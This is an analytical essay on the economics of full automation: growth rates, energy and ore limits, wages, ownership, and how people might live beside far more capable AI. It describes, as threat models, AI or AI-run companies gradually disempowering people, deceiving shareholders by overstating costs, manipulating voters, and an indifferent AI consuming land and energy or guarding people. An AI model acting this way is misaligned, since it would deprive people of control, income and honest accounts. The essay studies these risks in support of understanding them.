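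Binder considers these rates conservative because they are based on today's production methods. *Part 3* estimates that an economy could double every four to eight months if it changed those methods, without inventing anything. It could do without offices, for instance, and build cheap machines that didn't last. When output doubles every year, a machine that works for 30 years is a negligible part of the economy for almost all its life. Factories might also return to older methods that used more workers and less equipment, since robot labour would be cheap.

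#### Starting from the economy that exists

An economy growing at its maximum rate would consist mostly of machinery, metals and construction. The American economy produces a lot of health care, housing and entertainment, so it would have to change before it could grow that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models that change, assuming that nobody's consumption falls. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries because they are already large and need a lot of capital for each unit of output.

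With half of all output going into investment and an average construction delay of six months, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Scrapping unwanted shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most. The economy would therefore come nowhere near doubling in the first year after full automation. Binder expects goods to become more expensive at first, because investors would bid against everyone else for machine tools and construction crews.

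### Delays and permits

A half-built factory produces nothing, and waiting costs more in a fast-growing economy. *Part 3* shows this with a simple equation. If capital could reproduce itself at the rate *a* without any delay, and each new piece of capital takes τ years to start work, the growth rate is

g = a × e^(−gτ)

where e is about 2.718. With *a* at 0.8 a year and no delay, the economy doubles in about 10 months. A delay of one year makes that 17 months, and a delay of two years makes it 22. Delays also limit what better technology can achieve. With a one-year delay, machines that reproduced ten times as efficiently would make growth only about three times as fast.

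The delay that counts is about half the construction time, because builders install things throughout construction. Most large factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. He leaves out the years a customer may wait for a large transformer, on the grounds that most of the wait is queueing. That makes sense once transformer factories are growing as fast as everything else, but the queues would get longer in the first years of a boom.

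*Part 3* also assumes that AI reduces the time spent on regulation to zero, which is a lot to assume for power stations and mines. A two-year wait for a permit to break ground would matter less than it seems to, because a firm can apply early and has no steel or concrete tied up in the meantime. An inspection that keeps a finished plant idle would slow growth much more. A limit on how much land or water industry may use would stop growth however early firms applied.

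Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but doubts it could prevent growth. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another, and a country that did without them would fall behind its rivals. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. According to a summary of his interview with Forethought, output would double almost every year even under heavy regulation.

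This argument is stronger for steel mills than for the current AI production stack. Few firms make advanced lithography machines and fast memory, so a handful of governments could hold back everyone else as long as no permissive country could build its own versions. Binder expects that someone would eventually try to build them for the reward.

### Ore, oil and electricity

Industry would have to mine lower-grade ore as it grew. Binder worries most about copper. Mined ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. *Part 1* estimates that an economy ten times larger would be mining ore with about 0.15 per cent. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock crystals instead of sitting in separate grains, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

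Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would take only about 0.02 a year off the growth rate during the first few doublings. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, iron, which a growing economy needs most, is abundant, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one but weighs half as much. Binder warns that the appendices containing these estimates relied heavily on AI and are less polished than the rest. One reader calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, so electronics would have to use much less of both.

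Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels that remain. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. A large machine economy would therefore have to run on electricity, most likely from the sun.

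*Part 4* compares power sources by their energy payback time, the time a source takes to produce the energy used to build it. An economy can't grow faster than the reciprocal of its power source's payback time. A power supply built entirely from today's solar farms takes nearly 1.6 years to pay back all the energy that went into it, so growth can't exceed 0.64 a year. With the rest of the economy included, the maximum falls from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, and the doubling time rises from 7 months to 17. These figures omit most of the batteries that factories would need at night. Binder agreed with a reader that the four hours of storage in an earlier calculation was far too little.

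Binder thinks better panels could remove this limit. Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. A thin panel that lasted only a year might take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it, even including storage and 1,000 kilometres of cable. The whole power industry could then double in about two weeks, or in a month if every delivery took several days. This design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody has yet produced on a large scale. The calculation also shows only that energy wouldn't limit growth. Binder says that chips and robots might, and that he finds them harder to analyse from basic physics. The calculation also doesn't cover how all this industry would affect the temperature and the air.

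### What the tables leave out

The table of 398 industries is very coarse by engineering standards, though detailed for economics. One row may cover thousands of products, so a missing part doesn't show up if it costs little. A reader of *Part 1* thought that making enough advanced chips would probably be the main obstacle, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chip factories are only a small share of the capital a growing economy needs, so the economy could spend far more on them and start building them earlier. He admitted that a larger sector might hide a bottleneck, and added this to his list of things to check.

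His reply treats a gap in closure as a matter of cost, but a gap means that the economy can't make something it needs. The calculation also ignores foreign trade. It counts the lithography machines that American firms buy from the Netherlands as if American factories could make them by their usual methods. An economy with every other industry in place would still have to learn to make these machines, and having more steel would not speed up that learning.

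Some tasks might also resist automation for a long time. Binder answers that people freed from other tasks could do these. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about 20-fold before it ran out of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned those tasks too. This assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining jobs and live near them, which Lee doubts. Growing 20-fold takes a little over four doublings, so if the economy doubled every year, AI would have only about four years to learn the remaining tasks.

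The economists Jones and Tonetti consider the same sort of obstacle but reach a very different result. In their model, the tasks that people still do are "weak links", which limit output even when machines do most of the others. Automation makes output only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. They call the paper very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast tasks become automated. That estimate matters a great deal because Binder's calculation starts after the weak links have gone.

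Others doubt that anyone would want so much output. One reader of *Part 1* asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another answered that machines could keep building machines without customers, and that rival states could spend any amount on an arms race. The first reader agreed that this was possible but didn't see why it would be the norm. Binder's own answer is that most of the world is still poor. Giving everyone the living standard of a rich American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

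### The historical record

No economy has come near these speeds. China's economy grew at around 10 per cent a year for about three decades, doubling roughly every seven years, and no other large country has sustained such a pace for so long. A sceptic can reasonably ask why a machine economy should be expected to grow at seven times that speed.

*Part 3* reports that American input–output tables for 1947 imply a maximum growth rate more than twice today's. Factories then used less machinery for each unit of output, so the machinery could have reproduced itself sooner. Yet the economy took decades to double. Binder attributes this to firms having to pay for scarce workers and continually replacing them with expensive machines. If so, rapid growth has been physically possible for at least 80 years, and scarce labour has held growth back.

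But cheap labour alone has never been enough to double a country's output in a year or two. Many countries have had far more workers than jobs, yet they lacked skills, machines and capable management, and used most of their output to feed people. Binder assumes that AI would supply the skills and management in any quantity, and that robots wouldn't need food. No country has ever had such workers, so history offers no test of that assumption.

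### When the growth would begin

Binder's calculation begins on the day when machines can do every job. It can't be used to predict when that day will come, and he says nobody knows whether it will be in 2030 or 2050.

This explains why growth forecasts differ so much. *Part 1* argues that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. It adds that they may be right, but that this is a claim about technology rather than economics. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* rejects the most extreme forecasts but still expects AI to bring a sudden increase in the pace of change. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives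 very little indication of how likely it is.

Lee could accept all of Binder's arithmetic and move his forecast only a little, because only 10 to 20 of his 50 years are for mass-producing robots. The other 30 to 40 are for inventing a fully capable prototype. In Binder's model, factories running emergency hours make about 20 million robots in the first four years and have made hundreds of millions by the eighth. If that is right, Lee's date might come forward by about ten years, to the 2060s.

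The same model casts doubt on Cotra's forecast of only a year or two between AI mastering remote work and making chips. Binder's economy takes about four years to build its first 20 million robots, even though it starts with robots that can already do everything. Cotra's forecast could still be right if AI needed only a few million robots, or if companies had built most of the robots before the software was ready.

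## People supported as owners, pensioners or workers

An economy that doubled every year or two would soon produce far more than people could use. But if machines did all the work, most people would have nothing to sell in return for a share of the output. They would need some other claim to it, such as a pension or a dividend.

The best reason to think they could live well is that supporting them would take only a small share of a much larger economy. World output is roughly $125 trillion a year. If it grew tenfold, a 10 per cent tax would fund payments of about $15,000 a year, at today's prices, to everyone alive. After three more doublings, a tax of a little over 1 per cent would raise the same amount.

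### Retirement from birth

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to reason like people by 2030 to 2040. Governments would tax the robot companies and pay out the money as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He thought this change could come through American social security, which voters knew and which already moved money from workers to the retired. He also mentioned a proposal by James Albus, a government automation expert, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries.

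Moravec's scheme keeps most of today's company law. Robot companies could own property and sign contracts, but only people could vote, and the voters' main job would be to protect their pensions. They would require every company to build the law, including human rights and limits on monopoly, into its software so that the company would not want to cheat. Law-abiding companies would also have to act together against any that broke the law.

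The companies would earn most of their income from human customers, who would have money because of the tax on the companies. The companies would need that income to pay the tax, their largest expense. Moravec's law would make machines depend on people again after the machines had stopped needing human labour, but only as long as somebody could collect the tax.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, relies on property law rather than votes to protect people. In a blog post quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they care most about whether the inhabitants respect their property. He thinks people could live comfortably on their "retirement income", though not at the centre of events, if robots kept the peace with them under the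 same law the robots used among themselves.

His colleague Bryan Caplan restates the forecast in *What the Future Holds*. In this forecast, intelligent machines vastly outnumber people and can replace them cheaply, so wages for both fall to subsistence. The machines have only their wages, while people also own land, capital and many robots. Caplan calls this "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who expected people to go on getting richer, and Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to keep them poor.

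The two scenarios could fail in different ways. Moravec's depends on a government being able to tax companies much cleverer than itself. Hanson's depends on courts enforcing old property titles, and on people holding such titles before wages collapse. Anyone who owned nothing would have to rely on charity.

Moravec's real-world example was the Gulf oil states, which spread their new wealth widely among their citizens within a generation. Foreign workers did much of the labour, yet the benefits went to citizens. This supports Moravec and Hanson, since people shared in the wealth because of their legal status rather than their usefulness.

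### What a wage could buy

Some people expect comparative advantage to let workers keep earning a living however capable machines become. Suppose that in an hour a robot can build 100 motors or clean 200 solar panels, while a person can build one motor or clean 20 panels. The robot is better at both jobs, but in the six minutes it needs to clean 20 panels it could build ten motors. A person who cleans them gives up only one motor. If the robot's owner pays the person five motors to clean 20 panels, the owner ends up with five more motors than if the robot had cleaned them, and the person ends up with four more than if they had spent the hour building motors.

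Any price between one and ten motors for an hour of cleaning leaves both sides better off, so some trade is always possible. But ten motors may be worth less than a meal. If the owner can get another hour of robot time for $1, a motor costs one cent to build, and no owner will pay a person more than ten cents for an hour of cleaning. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food.

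Food could also become more expensive, because the land and energy that feed a worker have other uses. A tenth of a hectare of good farmland can grow enough plant food for one person, or about 120 watts of food energy. Solar panels on the same plot might average ten kilowatts in a sunny place, enough to run a server with eight data-centre chips. If the AI on that server earned more than the worker did, the landowner could charge more rent than the worker could pay. This might take a long time, since panels can go in deserts where crops don't grow.

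#### How far wages might fall

Epoch AI's argument uses a standard model in which the wage is

w = (1 − α)A(K/L)^α

Here K is capital such as factories and roads, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. AI that can do any job counts as extra labour. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. That share has been between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel.

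If α is 0.35 and labour grows a hundredfold while capital and technology stay the same, wages fall to 100^(−0.35) of their old level, or about a fifth. An American who earned $40,000 a year would then earn $8,000, still far above the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. Someone who earned $2,000 a year would earn $400, well below the line. Labour would have to grow nearly 30,000-fold for the American's wage to fall to the line.

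Epoch AI thinks capital might lag behind because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. But it accepts that AI would help build the railways too. If capital also grew a hundredfold, K/L and wages would return to their starting levels, and any improvement in technology would raise wages further. Binder's growth calculations describe such an economy, in which robots and factories increase together.

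Epoch AI is more pessimistic about the long run, because investment can't create more land. In the same kind of model, if landowners receive 5 per cent of all income and labour and capital both grow a hundredfold, wages fall by about a fifth. A 26 per cent improvement in technology makes up the loss. Millionfold growth would only halve wages. Limited land therefore becomes a serious threat to wages only once technology has almost stopped improving, or if land is much harder to do without than the model assumes.

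Epoch AI argues that technology must eventually stop improving, because productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine economy that doubled every year would approach any such limit much sooner. Epoch AI's author guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. These figures don't come from the model, and they also allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer dealing with people.

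#### When automation would raise wages

Trammell, whom Patel introduced in a 2026 interview as Epoch's head of economics, thinks many people are too sure that full automation would lower wages. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he shows that the effect on wages depends on whether people still add something that machines don't, and on what happens to output when the numbers of workers and machines both double.

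| Doubling all workers and machines | Wages if people still add something distinctive | Wages if machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles output, because land or materials are short | Could rise or fall | Fall |
| Doubles output | Rise | Could rise or fall |
| More than doubles output | Rise | Rise |

He uses the table to answer the common worry that no one would pay you a decent wage if a robot could do your job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour that could do a day's skilled work would be worth a lot, so power companies could charge a lot for it. The robot's hour in the motor example might then cost far more than $1. The economist Pascual Restrepo finds that wages would converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce human work. By the same reasoning, that value could be low or high. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell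 and Korinek, 2023) also concludes that wages could rise or fall.

The table assumes that all capital is alike, and Trammell warns that wages could fall even where the table shows a rise. Steel can go into tools that people use or into machines that work alone. If making the machines becomes more profitable, firms stop making the tools. In his model, with α at 0.35, a tenfold improvement in machine-only production cuts wages to 29 per cent of their former level. To prevent the fall, technology that helps human workers would have to improve a little over half as fast as machine-only production. Wages could also rise for some workers while falling for almost everyone else.

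The Epoch AI author replied that his conditions for falling wages were almost the same as Trammell's. The two differ mainly over how likely those conditions are. Trammell added that he might be the more pessimistic, because of the shift away from tools.

#### Working horses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares workers to horses in his book *Superintelligence*. For much of the nineteenth century, machines made horses more useful. Railways, for example, brought in more goods for horses to haul from the station. Then lorries and tractors replaced the horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and roughly three million by 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, but that work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

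The comparison shows that a long period of rising demand for a kind of labour can end. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen to people afterwards, because horses couldn't own land, vote or learn another trade, and their owners decided whether they bred. Bostrom himself expected people who owned capital to become very rich. According to a reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 17*, he assumed strong protection of property rights and allowed that people without capital might live on charity or redistribution.

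People keep most of the remaining horses because they enjoy riding them, and they might similarly pay for human company. The summary quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects wealthy people to go on hiring others as coaches, friends and motivators. Moravec argued that if all jobs were like this, money would pile up in the robot companies, because entertainers would have to buy food from them and robots don't buy tickets. He imagined warehouses full of goods that nobody could afford. The entertainers could earn a living only if their customers had dividends or pensions to spend.

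### Who owns the machines

Trammell expects most people eventually to live on investments or redistribution, even if wages do not fall. Many Americans today have little to invest. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent owned no stocks in 2022.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. For American incomes before redistribution it is 0.42, and for wealth it is 0.75. If wages disappeared and everyone kept their wealth in the same index fund, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

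Trammell and Patel expect the real figure to be higher still, perhaps 0.95, because poorer people own assets that are less useful to an automated economy. The poorest half of Americans have about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ageing house near Kansas City is of no use to a robot factory. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might hold solar panels. The fastest-growing AI firms, meanwhile, have often been private companies closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now.

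Governments could give people capital before it is too late. *Superintelligence 17* mentions a proposal to buy every citizen a portfolio of shares at age 18 and stop them from selling it for a while. Trammell points out that full automation weakens one of the usual objections to redistribution, which is that high taxes discourage people from working, because robots would do the work. High taxes could still discourage people from building more robots.

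Poor countries would find this hardest. They have been catching up with rich ones by importing machines and employing underused workers to operate them, which they can't do once robots do the work. Moravec suggested that they could attract robot companies with land, raw materials and low taxes. But a government that keeps taxes low has less to pay out in pensions, and he expected communities that taxed too heavily to lose their companies. Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, but no existing institution can levy one.

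### Whether old claims would last

Hanson argues that machines, or the few people who controlled them, would go on honouring shares and pensions because they would need the law for their own dealings. If a court let powerful companies take property from people who couldn't defend it, weaker companies would have reason to fear they were next. Young workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. No AI expects to become human, but each generation of AI might expect a better one to replace it, and so prefer a rule that protects obsolete owners.

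This works only if machines regard people as part of the same legal community. European settlers strictly enforced contracts among themselves while taking land from the peoples who already lived there, and they did not see this as a precedent that threatened their own farms.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their claims without any AI breaking the law or plotting to take power. Duvenaud, a co-author, argues that people have been protected because governments needed them, and the paper extends this argument to the economy. Once AI does people's work better than they do, competition pushes every firm and state to rely on them less.

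In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose two funds start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and doubles each year, while the other pays generous dividends to human owners and doubles every 20 months. After ten years, the second fund is 64 times richer than it was but holds only 6 per cent of the combined wealth. Its owners could still live in luxury unless the first fund, with 16 times as much wealth, outbid them for land and electricity.

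Human owners might avoid this by spending less, or by taxing the first fund. But a tax requires political power, and Kulveit and colleagues expect humans' political power to shrink too. They cite oil states, which Moravec had used as a model, as a warning. A government that lives on oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes has less need to listen to them, and an AI-funded government would have even less. It could also use AI to replace the soldiers and police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A universal pension would give citizens an income, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes or labor.

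#### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, co-author of *The Industrial Explosion*, disputes the economic part of this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If machines earn wages, competition among them may keep those wages low, and governments can tax those wages. He doesn't see why competition would make AI systems owners themselves, since a person can let an AI run a company unsupervised and still collect the profits.

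Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of people. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as all of humanity losing power despite well-aligned AI (AI that reliably does what people intend).

In the comments, a defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that formal power can become empty. British officials, for example, still do many things in the name of a king who decides almost none of them. Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave up power partly because they remembered it. If that history is a guide, the loss of human control might look more like open conflict than gradual change.

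The dispute matters less to people who own no shares. Davidson agrees that states would lose a reason to look after citizens whose work had no value. Whether an AI or a billionaire controlled the factories, pensioners would be asking for money with nothing to offer that the controller needed.

#### One bad year

An advantage of wages over other incomes is that workers who lose their savings can start earning again the next week, while pensioners who lose their pension may starve. Duvenaud's side made this point in reply to Davidson, who had asked why property rights would matter more than they do now if people lived on capital.

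Claims that replace wages would therefore have to survive every war, currency collapse and change of government. With a 1 per cent chance each year of being lost for good, they would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. With a 0.1 per cent chance each year, they would have a 90 per cent chance. Moravec's favourite example of a contented, prosperous country was Switzerland, which has been unusually lucky in avoiding such losses.

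People might also lose the ability to notice when someone is cheating them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that AI will soon have. After a few decades, few shareholders might be able to tell whether a robot company's costs were real, so its managers could overstate the cost of repairs and pay a smaller dividend. Moravec expected companies to understand human psychology well enough to steer their customers as adults steer toddlers, and the same skill would work on shareholders and voters.

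Davidson's remedy is for everyone to have an honest AI adviser. This could work very well, since a good adviser would read accounts more carefully than any shareholder does now. But people's income would then depend on the adviser's honesty, and Davidson says he would be much more sympathetic to the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* if AI were misaligned.

He also thinks a slow loss of power would give people time to notice and respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. Voters who saw their incomes falling might interrupt that advance. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, so people would become less able to resist as their reasons to do so grew. Both views could be right at different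 times, so it is important for people to secure their claims while strikes and elections still have some force.

#### Companies without owners

Moravec described another way for the arrangement to fail. High taxes and strict rules on Earth would encourage companies to move their research into space. A small colony on an asteroid could grow from local materials, like NASA's proposed lunar factory, and send new designs back to Earth. The parent company's rules would bind the colony as long as the company survived.

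But a company can go bankrupt and abandon its research division. In a 1995 Wired interview, recorded in Elon University's database of predictions, Moravec called such a division "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". It would be a self-sufficient AI population in Cotra's sense. *The Age of Robots* explains why the laws in its software would not constrain it for long. The division would be so far from people that the laws would rarely apply, and it would keep redesigning itself with no voters to approve the changes.

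Moravec's scheme makes such failures likely, because it relies on fierce competition to keep companies serving their customers, and competition ruins some of them. He suggested extending the companies' duty to police one another so that they would also defend the whole planet. He also hoped that the abandoned machines would behave decently, since a good reputation is valuable to anything very long-lived. By 1998, in his book *Robot*, he was less sure that ownership would mean much even on Earth. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) reports that he expected people to own the robot companies "only nominally" and perhaps to end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve. An abandoned division would lack even nominal owners and would pay no taxes or dividends, so people would get only what it left them.

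## People living on what AI leaves over

An indifferent AI, whose goals gave no weight to human welfare, would pay no taxes, dividends or wages unless someone could force it to. People might still live on what its industry spilled, threw away or hadn't yet used. This would be a form of commensalism, with people benefiting and the AI unaffected.

Many animals live off cities in this way. Rats eat what people drop, and falcons nest on office towers. More than half of Florida's manatees spend cold spells in the warm water that power stations discharge, though the stations weren't designed to help them. When a power company demolished two of these stations to build new ones, it installed heaters to keep the water warm in the meantime, because American law protects manatees.

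House sparrows had no such protection. In 1900, sparrows in cities ate the oats that cart horses spilled. Their numbers fell as cars replaced the horses, although nobody was trying to get rid of the birds.

### Heat, power, scrap and land

Heat would be the easiest leftover to find, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre comes out as warm air or water. Some Nordic towns already pipe this heat into homes. A house in a cold country might need five kilowatts in a freezing week, so a one-gigawatt data centre could warm about 200,000 houses, or some 450,000 people, if somebody maintained the pipes. This would help only people who live near a data centre in a cold place. The heat has few other uses. Even a perfect engine running between water at 50°C and a river at 10°C would turn only 12 per cent of it into work, and a greenhouse warmed this way would still need light.

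Electricity would be more useful. The world uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of energy, or 2.5 kilowatts per person. Suppose an AI also used 20 terawatts and ignored losses of 1 per cent. People who tapped those losses would have 0.2 terawatts, enough to give 80 million of them as much energy as the average person uses today. If the AI's energy use doubled six times, 1 per cent would be enough for five billion.

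But an efficient AI would try to reduce those losses. Power companies put up with theft when stopping it costs more than the electricity is worth, and cheap robots would make it worthwhile to stop much smaller thefts. If losses fell to a hundredth of 1 per cent, they would support 50 million people instead of five billion.

A person's food supplies about 100 watts, or 0.8 terawatts for eight billion people. If the food came from bacteria that grow on hydrogen, perhaps a tenth of the electricity used to make the hydrogen would end up as food energy, so feeding everyone would take about eight terawatts. Crops use sunlight even less efficiently. At a tenth of a hectare per person, eight billion people would need eight million square kilometres of good farmland, nearly the area of Brazil, and that farmland would receive some 1,600 terawatts of sunlight. Without synthetic fertiliser, which an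 indifferent AI would have no reason to make for them, they might need twice as much land.

Old solar panels could supply some of the electricity. If an AI with 20 terawatts of solar power discarded a twentieth of its panels each year, while they still worked at 80 per cent of their original output, people could collect 0.8 terawatts of capacity a year. If those panels lasted another ten years, people could build up to eight terawatts, enough to feed everyone on bacteria. This assumes that the panels are durable and that the AI discards them while they still work well. The thin panels in Binder's fast-growing economy would last only a year, so there would be little worth collecting.

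An AI that wasted less would recycle its own scrap and might also collect people's. Old cable is nearly pure copper, far richer than any ore, so the AI might strip abandoned cities before digging another mine.

Housing would be less of a problem, because people already have houses. They might also benefit from things the AI built for itself. For example, a flood wall around a chip factory might also keep a nearby village dry, but the AI would stop repairing the wall if it closed the factory. A town that relied on a data centre for heat would lose it when the data centre moved, just as manatees that winter in a power plant's warm water lose it when the plant closes. People would be much safer if they treated the leftovers as extra and kept their own fields, tools and skills.

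### The argument from plankton

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that an AI whose goals conflicted with ours would probably still cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. He compares this to how people treat other species. People look after bees because bees pollinate their crops, swim away from jellyfish because that is easier than exterminating them, and ignore most plankton.

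Brennan-Marquez thinks plankton may be the best comparison for people living beside a far more capable AI. If the AI spent its time making art or mastering Go, people might not notice. He infers that a catastrophe is unlikely from how often species coexist. He answers the objection that AI would be much more powerful than any animal by arguing that greater ability makes avoidance and cooperation easier as well as destruction, so it gives no reason to expect different odds.

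The inference depends heavily on which relations he counts. Most pairs of species, such as whales and desert beetles, never meet, so their coexistence is little evidence of what happens when one species wants another's habitat. A count of today's relations also leaves out those that ended in extinction. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about two-thirds of the world's genera of large land animals died out. Human hunters probably played a large part, though the climate was also changing. People resemble those animals more than they resemble plankton, which can double in number within days and live throughout the ocean.

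Brennan-Marquez's point about ability applies to deliberate choices. He accepts that people have destroyed rainforest species without meaning to, and that an AI might harm people in the same way. But an AI that never thought about people wouldn't weigh avoiding them against removing them, and as it became more capable it would build more and cause more side effects. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* similarly argues that an AI might ignore remote communities as harmless, but that they would still have to live with its waste heat.

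People also differ from plankton in that they might build a rival AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that people who had made one superintelligent AI could make another, so even an AI with no feelings about them would have a reason not to leave them alone. A commenter replied that the AI could assign several AI guards to each person without using much energy compared with what the person's own body used. People might survive under that arrangement, but the AI would be watching them.

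#### Sharing a flask

In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium* in a flask with one food supply, and one died out. When he paired the losing species with *Paramecium bursaria*, which fed near the bottom, both survived. Ugo Bardi applies this to people and machines in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude. He thinks Neanderthals vanished because they lived much as our ancestors did, while chimpanzees survived in wet forests where people didn't much want to live. Chimpanzees are now endangered, partly because people found uses for the forests.

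AIs don't eat, but they could still compete with people for sunlight, which people need for crops and AIs could use through solar panels. Bardi warns that people could be "paneled out".

### How much heat people could stand

An AI that used nuclear power or fossil fuels would need much less land, but it would add heat to the planet. All the energy that a factory or data centre uses eventually becomes heat, however clean its source. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates how much of this heat an Earth-like planet could receive and stay habitable.

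People used 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Sunlight supplies far more, about 340 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, averaged over day, night and all latitudes. Earth reflects some 30 per cent of it and absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, or 122,000 terawatts. Some estimates of how much heat Earth could take start from 174,000 terawatts, which wrongly includes the reflected light.

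Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is today's average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), Q is the added heat and F is the absorbed sunlight, both per square metre. The fourth root appears because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. The table applies the formula to energy from sources other than sunlight, starting from 20 terawatts.

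| Doublings of energy use | Added heat (watts per square metre) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1% | 0.75°C |
| 9 | 20 | 8% | 6°C |
| 10 | 40 | 17% | 11°C |
| 12 | 160 | 67% | 39°C |
| 12.6 | 240 | 100% | 54°C |

Balbi and Lingam take three warming thresholds from earlier research. Rapid warming of about 6°C might make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At 12°C of warming, large regions would be too hot for people and most other mammals. At about 42°C, the planet could begin losing its oceans to space. On these figures, people would be in serious danger after nine or ten doublings, well before the added heat equalled the absorbed sunlight.

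The danger would probably come sooner than the table suggests, because the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere. Warmer air, for example, holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam therefore regard the formula's results as underestimates. The heat from six doublings would be about as strong as today's greenhouse effect from human emissions, which has already warmed the planet by more than 0.75°C.

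Balbi and Lingam found that the planet would become uninhabitable within 1,000 years even if a civilisation's energy use grew by only about 1 per cent a year. Forethought estimates that the number of robots might at first double every year. If energy use did the same, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. Better technology might let output grow faster than energy use, which would keep the planet habitable for somewhat longer.

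#### Running on sunlight instead

Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the light anyway. Panels warm the planet mainly by being darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supplied. Real panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so over pale desert they might add 1.5 watts of heat per watt supplied, compared with about three for a nuclear power station.

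Solar power would take up a lot of land. Today's solar farms in sunny places average about ten watts per square metre, so six doublings from 20 terawatts would require 128 million square kilometres, nearly all the land on Earth that isn't under ice. Better panels, packed edge to edge, might need a quarter of that, which is still about two-thirds of the area people now use for crops and grazing. An AI could put some panels at sea, but running on sunlight would still push people off their farms at about the level of power use that would warm the planet by a degree or two if the power were nuclear.

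Bardi is more hopeful, because solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live. He estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of ice-free land is poor for solar power but habitable, including cloudy coasts, wet forests and the far north. This would be at least 40 million square kilometres, several times what eight billion people need for crops, though much of it is also poor for farming. He compares the edge of this land to a mountain treeline, above which grass grows because there are no trees to shade it.

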